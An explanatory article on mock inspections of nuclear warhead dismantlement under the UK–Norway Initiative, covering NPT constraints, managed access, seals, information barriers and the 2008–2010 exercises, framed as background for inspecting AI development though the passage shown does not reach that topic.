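# Mock inspections of nuclear warhead dismantlement (the UK–Norway Initiative and IPNDV) and what they offer for inspecting AI development

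## What warhead inspectors may and may not see

In a mock inspection of nuclear warhead dismantlement, teams practise a kind of inspection that no treaty yet provides for. One team plays a state that has promised to dismantle a warhead, another plays the outside inspectors who must judge whether it has done so, and a harmless object usually stands in for the warhead. The United Kingdom and Norway started a joint programme of this kind in 2007. From 2014, about thirty countries took the work further in the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). Both groups wanted to find out whether inspectors could confirm a dismantlement without learning the warhead's design. Mostly since 2023, researchers have proposed using the same methods in the data centres where companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models.

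In the nuclear exercises, the host is the state that runs the site and controls access to it, and the inspectors are the visiting team.

### Two duties in one treaty

Part of the difficulty is legal. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Hood, 2026). Article VI obliges both classes to negotiate towards disarmament "under strict and effective international control". *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), a summary by the Norwegian seismic monitoring institute NORSAR, takes this phrase as its starting point.

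Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA), however, forbids a nuclear-weapon state "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to receive or make them. A Norwegian inspector who studied an open British warhead could therefore put both governments in breach. In a joint working paper for the treaty's members, Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) said that the host must manage access so that it discloses no information useful to a bomb-maker, and that the inspectors must avoid learning any.

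So far, nuclear-weapon states have mostly inspected one another. *The role of non-nuclear weapons states in a disarmament regime* (Heireng and Enger, 2010), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, objects that this gives the rest of the world too little assurance that the weapons are gone. Using only inspectors from nuclear-weapon states would ease some worries about spreading weapon knowledge, but most national-security worries would remain, so secrecy would still be needed.

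Heireng and Enger also write that these states guard the amount of fissile material in a warhead (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that drives the explosion), its isotopic composition and its arrangement inside the weapon. All of this information can leak. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the casing and explosives around it absorb them in characteristic ways, so an observer with the full radiation spectrum could estimate much of the design. Tiny samples of contamination could reveal the composition. The United Kingdom's *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2004), a working paper for NPT members, reports that British technicians dismantling a warhead called Chevaline sampled the building's air and wiped the surfaces of containers, and found warhead materials outside the sealed glove boxes. Burjan and Keir (2007), both from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment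 (AWE), add in *Arms Control Verification* that finished components are harder to verify than plain material because their size, shape and mass are sensitive too.

### Access on the host's terms

Under managed access, a host lets people without security clearance into a sensitive site under agreed rules that protect its secrets. The nuclear exercises borrowed this practice from chemical weapons inspections. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that any member state of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has the right to request a "challenge" inspection.

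The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lists steps the host of an inspection may take to protect secrets. The host may remove papers from offices, log off computers, and cover secret objects or block views of them, which is called shrouding. It may ask the inspectors to pick a given number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It may also limit the analysis of samples to checking whether chemicals on the treaty's lists are present.

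In return, the host must allow as much access as it can. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides doesn't break the rules. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a closed room from the entrance.

Britain has rehearsed such visits since the early 1990s at AWE, which handles its warheads, and at nuclear submarine bases. Its policy since 1991 has been to give a chemical inspection team access to every building on an AWE site, but to manage that access at all times. In July 2003 it ran one of these exercises in the facility where it assembles and dismantles warheads. It reported that showing compliance with the chemical treaty had not been too difficult, even there, but that it expected showing compliance with a warhead treaty to be considerably harder.

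A chemical inspector only needs to know that the object under the shroud has nothing to do with chemical weapons, while a warhead inspector needs to know that the object is a warhead. The host has to hide the best evidence for that. Heireng and Enger point out that members of the chemical treaty may share the composition of chemical agents for peaceful purposes, but the NPT allows no such exchange about warheads.

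### A sealed box goes in, several come out

Suppose a warhead enters a room in a sealed box. The host's technicians work behind a closed door while the inspectors wait outside. Days later, several sealed boxes come out. One holds the pit, the core of plutonium or uranium. Another may hold the secondary, the part that supplies the fusion reaction, and the rest hold high explosive, electronics and other parts. The US Department of Energy regards a warhead as dismantled once technicians have separated the explosive from the fissile material, according to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a 2010 history by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo. It was published by VERTIC, the London organisation that observed the British–Norwegian exercises.

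The inspectors have seen neither the warhead nor its parts. They must infer from the boxes that there was a warhead, that it no longer exists and that nothing went missing along the way. A treaty would specify which object they follow, called the treaty-accountable item. It might be the whole warhead or only its pit, but Heireng and Enger argue that it must always include the fissile material.

The host could cheat before dismantlement begins. Cliff and colleagues report that Norwegian experts who reviewed the British research described two ways to do this. The host could present a warhead with a "defect", meaning that some of its fissile material has already been removed. It could also present a "spoof", an object that imitates a warhead, for example by giving off a suitable spectrum of neutrons and gamma rays. A spoof may be a defective warhead with extra parts to disguise the missing material.

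Once the door is shut, the host could take the real pit out through an undeclared exit and replace it with material hidden in the room. Secret removal of declared material is called diversion. To guard against it, a US Department of Energy study group proposed in 1997 that inspectors first search the room for nuclear components and undeclared exits. They would then check the declared warhead with a radiation measurement, seal its container and leave. When the warhead's parts came out in boxes, the inspectors would measure and seal the boxes with nuclear components, then search the room again for anything left behind.

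The boxes still have to travel to a store, and someone could open one on the way. Inspectors therefore need a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing where an item has been and that it is still the same item. Some reports call this "continuity of knowledge". The usual tools are tags that identify a container, seals that reveal whether anyone has opened it, cameras, and doorway detectors that register radioactive material passing through. *Verification of nuclear disarmament* (2005), the final paper in the British series, compares the evidence to a jar of coffee. The label and paperwork identify the contents. An intact foil seal and a weight greater than that of an empty jar support the label but don't prove it.

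Inspectors therefore need a measurement as well as seals, but the raw measurement is secret. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that takes the measurement and releases only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. The measurement can check for an attribute, which is an agreed property such as plutonium above a given grade. It can also compare the object's signature with a template, which is a signature recorded earlier.

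Each side then has to trust the equipment. The host checks that a device is safe and cannot leak secrets (certification), and the inspectors check that it works as agreed and that nobody has altered it (authentication). These checks conflict because whichever side last had the device to itself could have tampered with it. The terms vary. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, a 2010 summary, puts both checks under "equipment authentication", and British papers also use "authentication" for checks on the warhead itself.

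Inspectors face a separate difficulty, known as the initialization problem, in confirming that the object first presented to them is the warhead the host says it is. If the first box held a dummy, perfect seals and trustworthy detectors would show only that the inspectors had followed a dummy through the process. Heireng and Enger write that the inspector gets no technical drawings, exact weight or figures for the fissile material, and that the host has probably censored the weapon's documents and could easily have forged them.

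They suggest that inspectors aim only to confirm that the object contains enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, and that this material goes into monitored storage or is destroyed. The host could then build one fewer weapon, whatever the object was. This seems sound, but a host with spare plutonium could give up some of it and keep the warhead, so inspectors could confirm the material without knowing whether a weapon had been eliminated.

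### What earlier trials had found

In 1967, the US Department of Defense and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran Field Test 34, which measured the tradeoff between access and secrecy at four nuclear plants. American inspectors, nearly all of them serving officers, played the role of Soviet visitors. They examined 72 weapons, 32 of them fakes, and had to say which were real. Cliff and colleagues reproduce the results for four levels of access, each adding to the one before.

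| What inspectors could do with the weapons | Classified items exposed at this stage | Correct calls, real or fake |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the outside, weigh and measure | 2 | 48% |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 4 | 68% |
| Also take photographs and use neutron and gamma detectors | 6 | 75% |
| Also examine X-ray plates | 58 | 80% |

The X-ray plates raised the share of correct judgments by five percentage points and exposed 52 more classified items. Even the gain in accuracy is uncertain, since four-man teams did worse with the plates than without them. The plants did not try to conceal anything, so a careful host would have revealed less. But at the lowest level, the officials who ran the test concluded that many of the judgments were mostly guesses.

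The same test showed how easily a host can fool visitors in its own laboratory. Inspectors caught seven of 187 attempts to falsify the analysis of plutonium and uranium with doctored samples or rigged instruments, and they caught most of those seven because equipment failed or laboratory staff made mistakes. A team of three professional scientists performed every step themselves and still missed all 12 deceptions aimed at them. Skill helped little when the host controlled the instruments, so the later exercises had to take authentication seriously.

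In July 1989 the Soviet Union allowed a measurement with no protection for sensitive information. Five American scientists, whose government had discouraged them from going, boarded the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and placed a gamma-ray detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a missile's nuclear warhead. They ran it for around 20 minutes and kept the full spectrum, which had clear peaks for uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Most analysts agree that this revealed no sensitive design information. Thomas Cochran, who led the team, said they took only one reading because several at different distances might have revealed the layout of the warhead's stages. The two governments never repeated the experiment.

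The US Department of Energy study of 1996–1997, a paper exercise, compared four schemes, ranging from monitoring only the storage areas to observing the dismantlement itself. It concluded that inspectors could reach moderate confidence without receiving warhead design data. Observing the dismantlement with classified details masked added little. The study rated it "moderate", the same as a scheme in which inspectors stayed outside the room and relied on seals, sweeps and radiation measurements. The study found it very difficult to determine that an arriving object was a genuine warhead. Doing so might require a chain of custody starting at the military base, together with radiation signatures linking the warhead to its components.

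At about the same time, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites under the NPT, began the Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002) to let the IAEA monitor surplus weapon material without learning its secrets. Their experts reviewed every available way of measuring the material and found that each could reveal classified information if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore built and demonstrated a prototype information barrier that checked three attributes: whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was 0.1 or less, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

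The three parties managed this partly by leaving the initialization problem unsolved. They considered checking that items came from warheads, but decided that the security risks were too great and agreed to accept classified material without establishing its origin. They also didn't finish working out how to authenticate the device. The option they thought most workable was for the host states to build several copies, and for the IAEA to take one away to examine and seal the others. They left open what should happen if an inspection turned up an anomaly. New governments in Washington and Moscow lost interest, and the system was never used.

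Britain's own studies ran from 1998 to 2005. AWE staff took radiation measurements of two retired weapons and of the Trident warhead, then in service. They could detect fissile material from outside with fairly simple instruments, though often only from within a few metres. In a template comparison, two pits of the same type had matching signatures and a pit of another type had a different one. The staff also tried to infer the design from their data, and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors would have to use some of these techniques behind an information barrier.

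In May 2002 AWE staged a mock inspection inside its warhead assembly and disassembly area. The people who played foreign inspectors only pretended to lack security clearance, so the exercise did not test how real outsiders would behave or what they would need to see. The British government still concluded from it that managed access could let uncleared visitors some way into such a building, though with considerable disruption to normal work there. The government left for further study the question of how far to let them in without giving secrets away.

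### Britain looks for a partner

The British presented their final results in 2005 at the NPT Review Conference, which the treaty's members hold every five years. They invited other governments to discuss joint research, but the final paper promises only, in its last sentence, to explore "the possibility of some collaboration".

*The disarmament laboratory* (2019), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, traces the programme partly to Britain's internal conflict over its nuclear weapons and to a perceived need to lead on disarmament while the room for further cuts was shrinking. The institute therefore thinks it fair to ask how far Britain meant the research to contribute to disarmament. That doubt is more about how Britain would use the findings than about the measurements themselves.

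The 2005 conference ended without an agreed document. Norway responded by forming the Seven-Nation Initiative, an informal group that included Britain, to rebuild support for disarmament and non-proliferation. In 2006 it also set up a study group of arms control experts, who reviewed the British papers. They found the series somewhat fragmented and thought it focused at times on the technologies available instead of those verification needed. They wanted more attention to the people involved, including the trust that might grow between the two sides. They also warned that countries without nuclear weapons might distrust even a working information barrier, because scientists in the nuclear-weapon states had largely kept the subject to themselves. They proposed involving such countries early in the design.

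Norway and the United Kingdom recount that the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, the UK Ministry of Defence and VERTIC started a technical exchange in late 2006. Early the next year, four Norwegian laboratories met the ministry and AWE to plan a programme, which came to cover managed access and a jointly built information barrier. It was the first time a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state had tried to work together in this field.

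## The exercises in Norway, 2008 and 2009

The British–Norwegian programme's first practical exercise was an inspection in two parts. In December 2008 a British team visited a mock nuclear weapons site in Norway to learn its layout and negotiate the rules. In June 2009 the team returned to follow the dismantlement of a mock bomb.

There are two detailed accounts of these visits. Norway and the United Kingdom presented one, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), to the NPT's members. Cliff and colleagues wrote the other for VERTIC, the independent observer. VERTIC had also helped to start the programme and advised the planners, and its funders in 2010 included both countries' foreign ministries. But the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, paid for VERTIC's report, which describes several mishaps that the governments left out.

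### A bomb without secrets

According to FIIA, the British and Norwegian governments came under scrutiny over whether their cooperation might leak weapon information, even by accident, and so violate Articles I and II of the NPT. A joint planning team, at work since 2007, therefore designed an inspection in which nobody handled real secrets.

The team swapped the two countries' roles. Norwegians played the hosts, from a nuclear-armed "Kingdom of Torland", and Britons played the inspectors, from a "Republic of Luvania" that had no nuclear weapons. The exercises took place in Norway, so no Norwegian had to enter a British weapons site. The Norwegian hosts also had no warhead secrets to let slip, and the swap meant that each side had to argue the other's case.

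One drawback of the swap, which Cliff and colleagues mention only in passing, was that the Norwegian players didn't know which parts of a real dismantlement are the most sensitive. They protected whatever they thought most worth protecting, so the exercise could show how a host might guard information but not whether real secrets would have stayed safe.

The planners assembled Torland's "atomic weapons laboratory" from simple elements that might exist in any country's weapons complex. They used real buildings, most of which belonged to two research institutes at Kjeller, according to *Verifikasjon av kjernevåpennedrusting* (2009), a note from Norway's radiation protection authority, Statens strålevern. Some buildings stood in for the explosives stores and others for the places where Torland designed weapons or handled fissile material. A working repository for low- and medium-level radioactive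 waste served as the final store.

The bomb was a mock-up called Odin, which represented a 30-kiloton gravity bomb with a plutonium core, or pit (Høibråten 2011, *NWS and NNWS*). Instead of plutonium, it contained a surrogate source made of cobalt-60, which gives off gamma rays. Torland declared that it would dismantle its ten remaining Odins and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. The pit was the treaty-accountable item, and the job would be complete once the pit was in a monitored store.

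Heireng and Enger, in a 2010 study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), explain that the planners chose one bomb out of a larger arsenal because this is the easiest case to verify. Inspectors would find it much harder to establish how many warheads a country owns.

A fictional treaty, the "Portland Pact", gave the inspection its legal basis. The planners wrote a verification procedure for it, but not the treaty itself. The procedure set out each side's rights and expected conduct, and encouraged the host to volunteer extra measures to build trust. To make the bargaining believable, the planners invented histories, economies and security concerns for both countries, and gave Torland a full arsenal and a record of nuclear tests. They also made up "open-source" information for both teams to read beforehand.

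### Agreeing the rules, December 2008

Staff from the Norwegian laboratories rehearsed the first visit in November, and British colleagues attended to test the scenario. Reistad, Burjan and colleagues told NPT members the following May that the rehearsal was indispensable and had shown how much work was left (*Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, 2009).

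During the visit, the players stayed in role from the time they left their hotel until they got back. The hosts drove the inspectors to the site, trained them in the access rules and gave presentations. After a round of negotiation, the inspectors toured the explosives stores, the corridors, the receiving and dispatch area, the dismantlement and storage areas, and the repository. Escorts stayed close and shrouds covered sensitive objects. The inspectors could question facility staff only when the hosts gave them the opportunity.

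The inspectors wanted to trace the route that the bomb and its parts would take, find the points where they might lose track of them, and propose a seal, a measurement or an inspection for each one. They insisted on two safeguards everywhere, so that if one failed they could use the other to work out what had happened. They also had to plan for accidents, such as a fire alarm forcing the hosts to rush the bomb's nuclear part into storage halfway through a procedure.

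The two teams negotiated very differently. The British had held several preparatory meetings at home and arrived with a clear plan. They often paused the talks to confer in private, which Reistad and colleagues thought crucial for absorbing so much information. From the start they pressed the hosts, saying they would accept only a plan that could withstand international scrutiny, and that success depended on how far Torland cooperated. Cliff and colleagues report that the British players felt strongly that Luvania's reputation would suffer badly if Torland was later found to have fooled them.

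The Norwegian hosts were more cautious. They tried to draw out what the inspectors wanted, answered questions with prepared presentations and referred some matters to a higher authority. They liked to agree to things "in principle", which let them back out if they later found a problem. The inspectors suspected that the hosts might concede small points to distract from large ones. Both sides saw that a cynical host could cite health and safety rules to keep inspectors out of places it wanted to hide.

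The hosts refused outright when the inspectors asked to take a reading with the information barrier while the bomb was out of its container. The inspectors argued that this would tie the result to the bomb itself, because a reading through a closed container could come from something else inside. The hosts suspected a ploy, and the inspectors admitted that they also wanted more time to look at the bomb's shape and casing. The British players, whose own government would face such requests in reality, said a real host would decide case by case but would probably refuse. Still, the inspectors' argument was a good one, because without the reading they had a weaker link between the bomb and the cobalt.

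A small group from both teams then drafted a "Framework Monitoring Agreement" and circulated it for comment. It allowed the inspectors to use seals, radiation monitors, cameras and the information barrier, but required the hosts' staff to take all measurements while the inspectors watched. Under their own rules, the hosts would cancel the visit if any inspector failed to hand over forbidden items, and an inspector who left for any reason could not rejoin that part of the visit.

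The planners judged the visit a success that far exceeded their expectations. In the same presentation by Reistad and colleagues, VERTIC's early conclusions were that the work used a lot of resources and was likely to be intrusive, and that the prospect of an information barrier had been instrumental in getting the two sides to agree. VERTIC also warned that vague wording in a declaration always leads to uncertainty later.

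That warning soon proved right. The agreement lacked detail in several places, and the schedule left no time for another round of talks in character. The planners instead asked the British players to list what was missing and answered with the minutes of an imaginary workshop. Many of the British players later admitted that they hadn't read the minutes, and some Norwegians said it was hard to absorb a document they hadn't helped write. The governments report that both teams had thought most issues were settled, then found in June that many details still needed agreement. They don't say why, but VERTIC's account gives at least part of the reason.

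### A working day in June 2009

The dismantlement took several days. Before arriving, each inspector sent the hosts a short CV for an imaginary background check. A working day ran roughly as follows.

In the morning the two teams met in the inspector station, a room in the low-security part of the site where the inspectors could use their own equipment, analyse data, write reports and negotiate with few restrictions. The teams reviewed the day's planned dismantlement steps and the checks for them. The hosts also gave security briefings, with time for questions and for settling disagreements.

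The inspectors then went to the checkpoint at the edge of the high-security area. The hosts compared their identity documents with the details on file and took away telephones, watches and anything else that might conceal a recording device. The inspectors pretended to change into clothes supplied by the hosts, and the hosts searched each inspector with a metal detector. Each inspector received a numbered notepad and a pen. When the inspectors left, the hosts collected both and released the notes only after checking them for sensitive information.

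Inside, escorts and guards accompanied the inspectors. Shrouds covered objects that might reveal sensitive information, and markings showed where the inspectors could not go. The inspectors also had safety briefings and protective equipment. Høibråten writes that health and safety rules often limited them more than anything else.

The hosts supplied all the instruments for use in this area, and the teams simply pretended to have authenticated and certified them.

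Once inside, the inspectors first searched the empty rooms for radiation, since a hidden source could set off the information barrier when the bomb's container held nothing. They used one hand-held monitor for gamma rays and another for neutrons. Using both makes it harder to hide material, since lead that stops gamma rays lets many neutrons through. However, the stand-in pit was made with cobalt-60, which gives off no neutrons, so the neutron monitor could not have found it. The sweeps took a long time.

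Once a room was clear, the inspectors had to keep it that way. The two sides reduced the number of doors in use to the minimum, and the inspectors fixed seals to the inside of the building. They monitored every person, tool and container that went in or out, except sealed containers that the hosts had declared to hold the bomb or its parts.

The hosts supplied the seals, so they might have had identical ones ready to replace any they broke. To guard against this, the inspectors prepared each seal in their own station with a dab of adhesive containing glitter, which settled in a random pattern that would be very hard to copy. They photographed the pattern when they put up the seal and again when they checked it, then compared the pictures back in their station with their own software. They used "blink comparison", in which two images alternate rapidly on a screen and anything that has changed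 seems to jump. The governments found this very effective, although participants differed on whether to rely on human judgment or automate the comparison.

The plan also included closed-circuit television cameras, but only where the hosts considered the view harmless, such as a view of a ceiling or of an exit they had promised not to use. Høibråten lists the cameras as "notional", meaning that the players acted as though the cameras were there.

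The bomb arrived in a transport container. The hosts had let a few inspectors see its outer casing beforehand and had provided censored documents with a short history of the weapon, its dimensions and its serial numbers. The inspectors could check some of these details against the objects in front of them. They then watched a measurement with the information barrier. The players treated the cobalt as weapons-grade plutonium, so a green light counted as confirmation that plutonium was present.

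After that, the inspectors had to wait outside while the hosts removed the nuclear part of the weapon from the bomb casing and then separated the pit from the mock explosives. Photographs published by NORSAR show the hosts lifting the bomb out of its container and later removing a hatch to reach the pit, steps the inspectors were not allowed to watch.

After each stage they brought the pit out in a different sealed container, and the teams took another reading with the barrier. The inspectors checked all the other containers with ordinary radiation monitors and let those with no detectable radioactivity leave the building. They then sealed the container that held the pit.

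Each evening the pit went into an interim store that the inspectors had secured. After the dismantlement, the inspectors swept the rooms again for anything left behind, and the pit went to the repository. The inspectors also had photographs of themselves working on the site as evidence that they had carried out the agreed inspections. The two sides held the measurement data jointly until the hosts released it for use in the inspector station.

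### What the teams argued about

The June negotiations were mostly about small matters. The teams disagreed over plans of the buildings, photographs of inspectors inside them, measurements of the bomb, the use of publicly available images, serial numbers, and the surfaces to which inspectors could attach seals. Each had some value as evidence. For example, a serial number could link an object to its paperwork, and an inspector without a good plan could miss a door, but a plan might also show how a weapons plant works.

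At first the inspectors had a slight advantage. Torland had invited them, and they reminded the hosts of it. Because Luvania had no nuclear weapons, Torland also could not threaten to demand the same access in return, as the United States and the Soviet Union could when they inspected each other. If the inspectors went home dissatisfied, Torland would have gained nothing by opening its site.

That advantage didn't last. The inspectors realised that the outside world would judge their conclusions as well as the hosts' behaviour, and they felt growing pressure to deliver the inspection they had agreed to. The governments mention this pressure, and Cliff and colleagues add that the British players felt the balance of power had reversed by June. The hosts had needed to show in December that they were cooperating, but by June the inspectors had to show that their plan worked, so they had their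 own reason to avoid a breakdown.

The hosts also became less accommodating as the inspectors kept asking for things beyond the agreed scope. Earlier, they had been willing to concede points that affected neither national security nor the spread of weapon knowledge, and the inspectors took this as a sign of trust. Each side thought it was being reasonable, because inspectors want to close any gap they notice on site, and hosts see any addition to the activities they have approved as a new risk.

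A more technical reason for caution was that answers that are harmless one at a time can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a host tells the inspectors what a loaded container weighs, and on another day lets them weigh the same container empty. The difference between the two figures is the weight of the bomb. The FFI study warns that inspectors will learn about a weapon "bit by bit", and that worry about how much they could learn in total could lead nuclear-weapon states to oppose any direct role for countries without nuclear weapons.

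The governments suggest that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has collected all of them and can judge what they would reveal together. This would protect the host, but the inspectors could not rely on any part of their plan until late in the negotiations. It also works badly with requests that nobody can foresee, and there were many of those in June.

A host cannot always explain why it considers something sensitive, as Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledge, because the reason may itself be secret. When it refuses without giving a reason, inspectors have no direct way to tell whether it is protecting a design or hiding a theft. They can only ask for other evidence, which adds to the total of what they know.

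The same difficulty starts with the host's declaration, before any inspector arrives, because inspectors can confirm only what the host has declared. If the declaration doesn't state the amount of plutonium, for example, nobody can set the information barrier to check that amount. Høibråten concludes that a declaration with too little information will leave the inspectors without trust or confidence, however smoothly the visit goes.

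### Peeling seals and missing escorts

Several controls that seemed sound in the plans failed in use. The hosts had too few people to guard the inspectors and help with the inspection at the same time. Facility staff had to do both jobs and were sometimes unsure which one they were doing. The governments admit that the inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

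VERTIC's account is less favourable to the hosts. The plan was for the hosts' staff to take all the measurements, but because of a misunderstanding the inspectors took them all, and Torland "lost control over a major aspect of the verification process". VERTIC may be exaggerating slightly, since one of NORSAR's photographs shows a host operating the information barrier while an inspector looks on. But even a few unsupervised readings would be a serious lapse at a real weapons plant.

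The governments suggest making escorts responsible for particular areas, objects or activities, so that each has to master only the rules that apply to them. That would probably require more staff. In a building that limits the number of people inside, this would leave room for fewer inspectors, and the inspection would go more slowly. Cliff and colleagues add that hosts should rehearse before visitors arrive.

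The seals had more ordinary problems. Some peeled off the painted walls. The inspectors could attach a seal almost anywhere, but they struggled to photograph the glitter on seals in awkward corners. Putting up and checking so many seals took a long time. The vehicles that moved the containers were almost impossible to seal to the inspectors' satisfaction. Høibråten says some types of seal were not fit for purpose.

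The seals had to last only a few days. The governments note that over a longer period, a host with a state's full resources could find and exploit any weakness. Cliff and colleagues suggest more research on enclosures that would show signs of any tampering, such as a box around a piece of equipment or an outer pack around a container. Inspectors could then protect one well-designed enclosure instead of every gap in a wall or a lorry.

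Only VERTIC's account mentions that an employee at the site, whom nobody had briefed about the exercise, pulled on a door and disturbed some of the seals. The inspectors had imaginary cameras as a second safeguard at that point, and imaginary footage from them explained what had happened. The incident shows that an innocent person can produce the same evidence as a cheat, and that inspectors need some way to tell the two apart. It is much weaker evidence that cameras would provide one, but the governments write that the exercise has shown cameras to be useful in places where they pose no great security risk.

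Some of the shrouds covered tools that the hosts needed for the dismantlement, so the inspectors could neither look at the tools nor seal them. A shroud might have hidden a shielded radioactive source that could pass for the pit, or a shielded container for removing the real one. A radiation sweep might not have detected either. Nobody solved this problem, and the governments say only that it needs further thought.

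The inspectors blamed themselves for some of the gaps. They said they had rushed to get the work done and should have first considered how a host might cheat and which methods were most likely. The plans they received did not show enough of the buildings in three dimensions. Some kinds of building would be difficult to inspect under any plan, especially those with earth heaped against the walls, where the earth could hide a cavity that inspectors cannot walk around.

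A method that worked in the exercise might not work in a real plant. At Kjeller the inspectors could sweep the rooms freely because the rooms had never held a weapon. The FFI study notes that a real dismantlement building may contain traces of material from earlier work, and that a sweep could then reveal things the host has to protect. It proposes a new building used only for monitored dismantlement. The inspectors could watch its construction to check that it had no hidden rooms or doors. This seems the most convincing answer to several of the problems, though a state would have to be planning to dismantle many weapons to justify the expense.

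### Sure of the route, unsure of the bomb

At the end of the visit the inspectors wrote a report and gave it to the hosts for comment. They said they had been able to use every technique they thought necessary to keep an unbroken chain of custody. The information barrier had confirmed the declared material all four times they used it, and they called the hosts' cooperation "exemplary". They concluded with high confidence that the objects declared to be the Odin weapon and its containers had gone through the declared process.

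The hosts replied that they had found the requests for extra information reasonable and that the visit had not compromised national security. These judgments were generous, given that inspectors had been left alone with containers and the hosts had become more resistant to their demands during the week. Familiarity may explain some of this generosity. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) observe that the two teams became friendlier as the week went on. They note that the same thing happens in real inspections, where it can help to build trust but needs careful handling if both sides are to keep their professional distance.

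The value of the inspectors' confidence depends on what they had a chance to detect. Cliff and colleagues record that nobody on the host side attempted any evasion. Unlike the American field test of 1967, the exercise therefore gave no count of how often a host could fool inspectors. The inspectors knew they had carried out their procedures but did not learn whether those procedures would have caught a cheat. The governments wrote that any discussion of confidence ideally needs some way of measuring it.

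They did identify several moments when the hosts could have removed material or substituted a fake. They thought a real host might not have dared to use these openings, because it could not have predicted them or counted on their happening again. That is a fair point about accidents such as a missing escort, but it applies less well to shrouded tools or instruments the host supplied, since a state could prepare to exploit those months in advance. The 1967 test had shown how much a host gains by controlling the instruments, and the teams in Norway only pretended to authenticate theirs, apart from some separate work on the barrier.

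The inspectors could say even less about what the object had been at the start, since none of their methods could show that it was an Odin bomb. The barrier had tested only for the declared radioactive material, so any container with enough cobalt-60 should have produced a green light. The Trilateral Initiative's prototype had also tested the grade and mass of plutonium, and Cliff and colleagues think that leaving out these tests made it much harder to establish that a warhead was present. Britain and Norway planned to add both tests, but they expected that even a better barrier could show only that an object was consistent with a nuclear weapon.

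The documents helped a little, but the inspectors said they would need measurements to back them up. The governments had not set out to solve this initialization problem, and the exercise left it unsolved, as the earlier studies had. The governments concluded that a country without nuclear weapons should be able to help maintain the chain of custody, but that its role in confirming the warhead's identity was unclear.

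FIIA's fairly cool assessment of these first years is that the two countries made more progress in understanding each other than in solving technical problems, and that the work was valuable mainly because they did it together. Over the same period Britain and the United States, which may share nuclear secrets under a 1958 agreement, measured classified objects and held managed-access exercises in real weapon assembly plants. FIIA does credit the Norwegian work with making it seem normal for a nuclear-weapon state to discuss verification with a country without such weapons. Norway first faced a host with real secrets to protect in December 2010, when Britain took over the role of Torland.

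## A guarded host: the 2010 exercise in Britain and the student trials

The exercises in Norway had used sites with little real security, so the hosts could only act out the precautions of a weapons plant. The planners concluded that the security they had acted out was too light, and that a real plant would also have stricter safety rules. In December 2010 they held a third exercise to find out how much a host's precautions would hinder the inspectors.

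The 2010 exercise took place at a site of AWE, Britain's warhead establishment, and the two countries swapped roles. Experts from AWE and the Ministry of Defence played the hosts, from nuclear-armed Torland, and Norwegians played the inspectors, from Luvania. The Norwegian team had experience inspecting for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, working on national controls on nuclear material, and playing the hosts in the earlier exercises.

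The building was in a low-security area and was not used for Britain's own dismantlement work. AWE's security staff added checkpoints and barriers like those at a weapons plant. These arrangements satisfied the planners that the Norwegians would learn nothing the NPT forbids them to know.

The fictional treaty and its documents stayed the same, but the task was much smaller. The inspectors paid a "familiarisation visit" to one building, the storage and receipt facility where a bomb would first arrive in its container, instead of following a bomb through dismantlement. They had to learn the routes and processes, look at the container, try out seals on it and think about how to monitor the building later. They had one day to negotiate and one to visit, and everyone spent a third day reviewing what had happened.

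The planners also rewrote the hosts' role. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the planners described Torland's team as putting security first, having little experience of inspections and reacting to requests instead of offering help. According to slides the two countries showed to NPT members in May 2012, the hosts were also to discuss options "in principle only". The planners expected a more confrontational visit and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. They would call the exercise a success if it fully explored how security affected an inspection, even if the inspection itself went badly.

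### A day of refusals

The inspectors arrived with a health and safety plan, draft procedures and an outline of their final report. They expected a detailed briefing, access to every relevant area and drawings that would show how someone might smuggle material out, but the hosts gave them very little of this.

| What the inspectors asked for | The hosts' answer | The reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
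| Plans of the buildings | No | The layout was part of the site's physical security |
| Satellite (GPS) readings to confirm the location | No, and host staff could not take them either | Site security |
| Details of transport vehicles and timetables | No, and inspectors could not watch the transport | Transport security was particularly sensitive |
| How the container was built | No | The container helped to protect the bomb |
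| Background radiation readings | Left to later technical talks | They might reveal what went on in the building |
| A measurement of the bomb behind an information barrier | Yes, in principle | The barrier would protect sensitive information |

The hosts' declaration said only that Torland had ten Odin gravity bombs in storage and that the Odin was a plutonium weapon. They also refused to add anything about the bomb's design, citing Article I of the NPT. They defended most of their other refusals as protection against theft or attack. Revealing a warhead's design cannot be undone, whereas a site can change its guards' routine or move a fence after inspectors have seen it.

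In a paper for the treaty's 2015 review conference, Norway and the United Kingdom suggested that states use this difference. Two governments could exchange some information about the physical protection of their sites and keep it from the public. The host could then strengthen its security in other ways to make up for the disclosure. This seems a promising way to reduce refusals, although a host would have to believe that the inspectors' government could keep the information safe.

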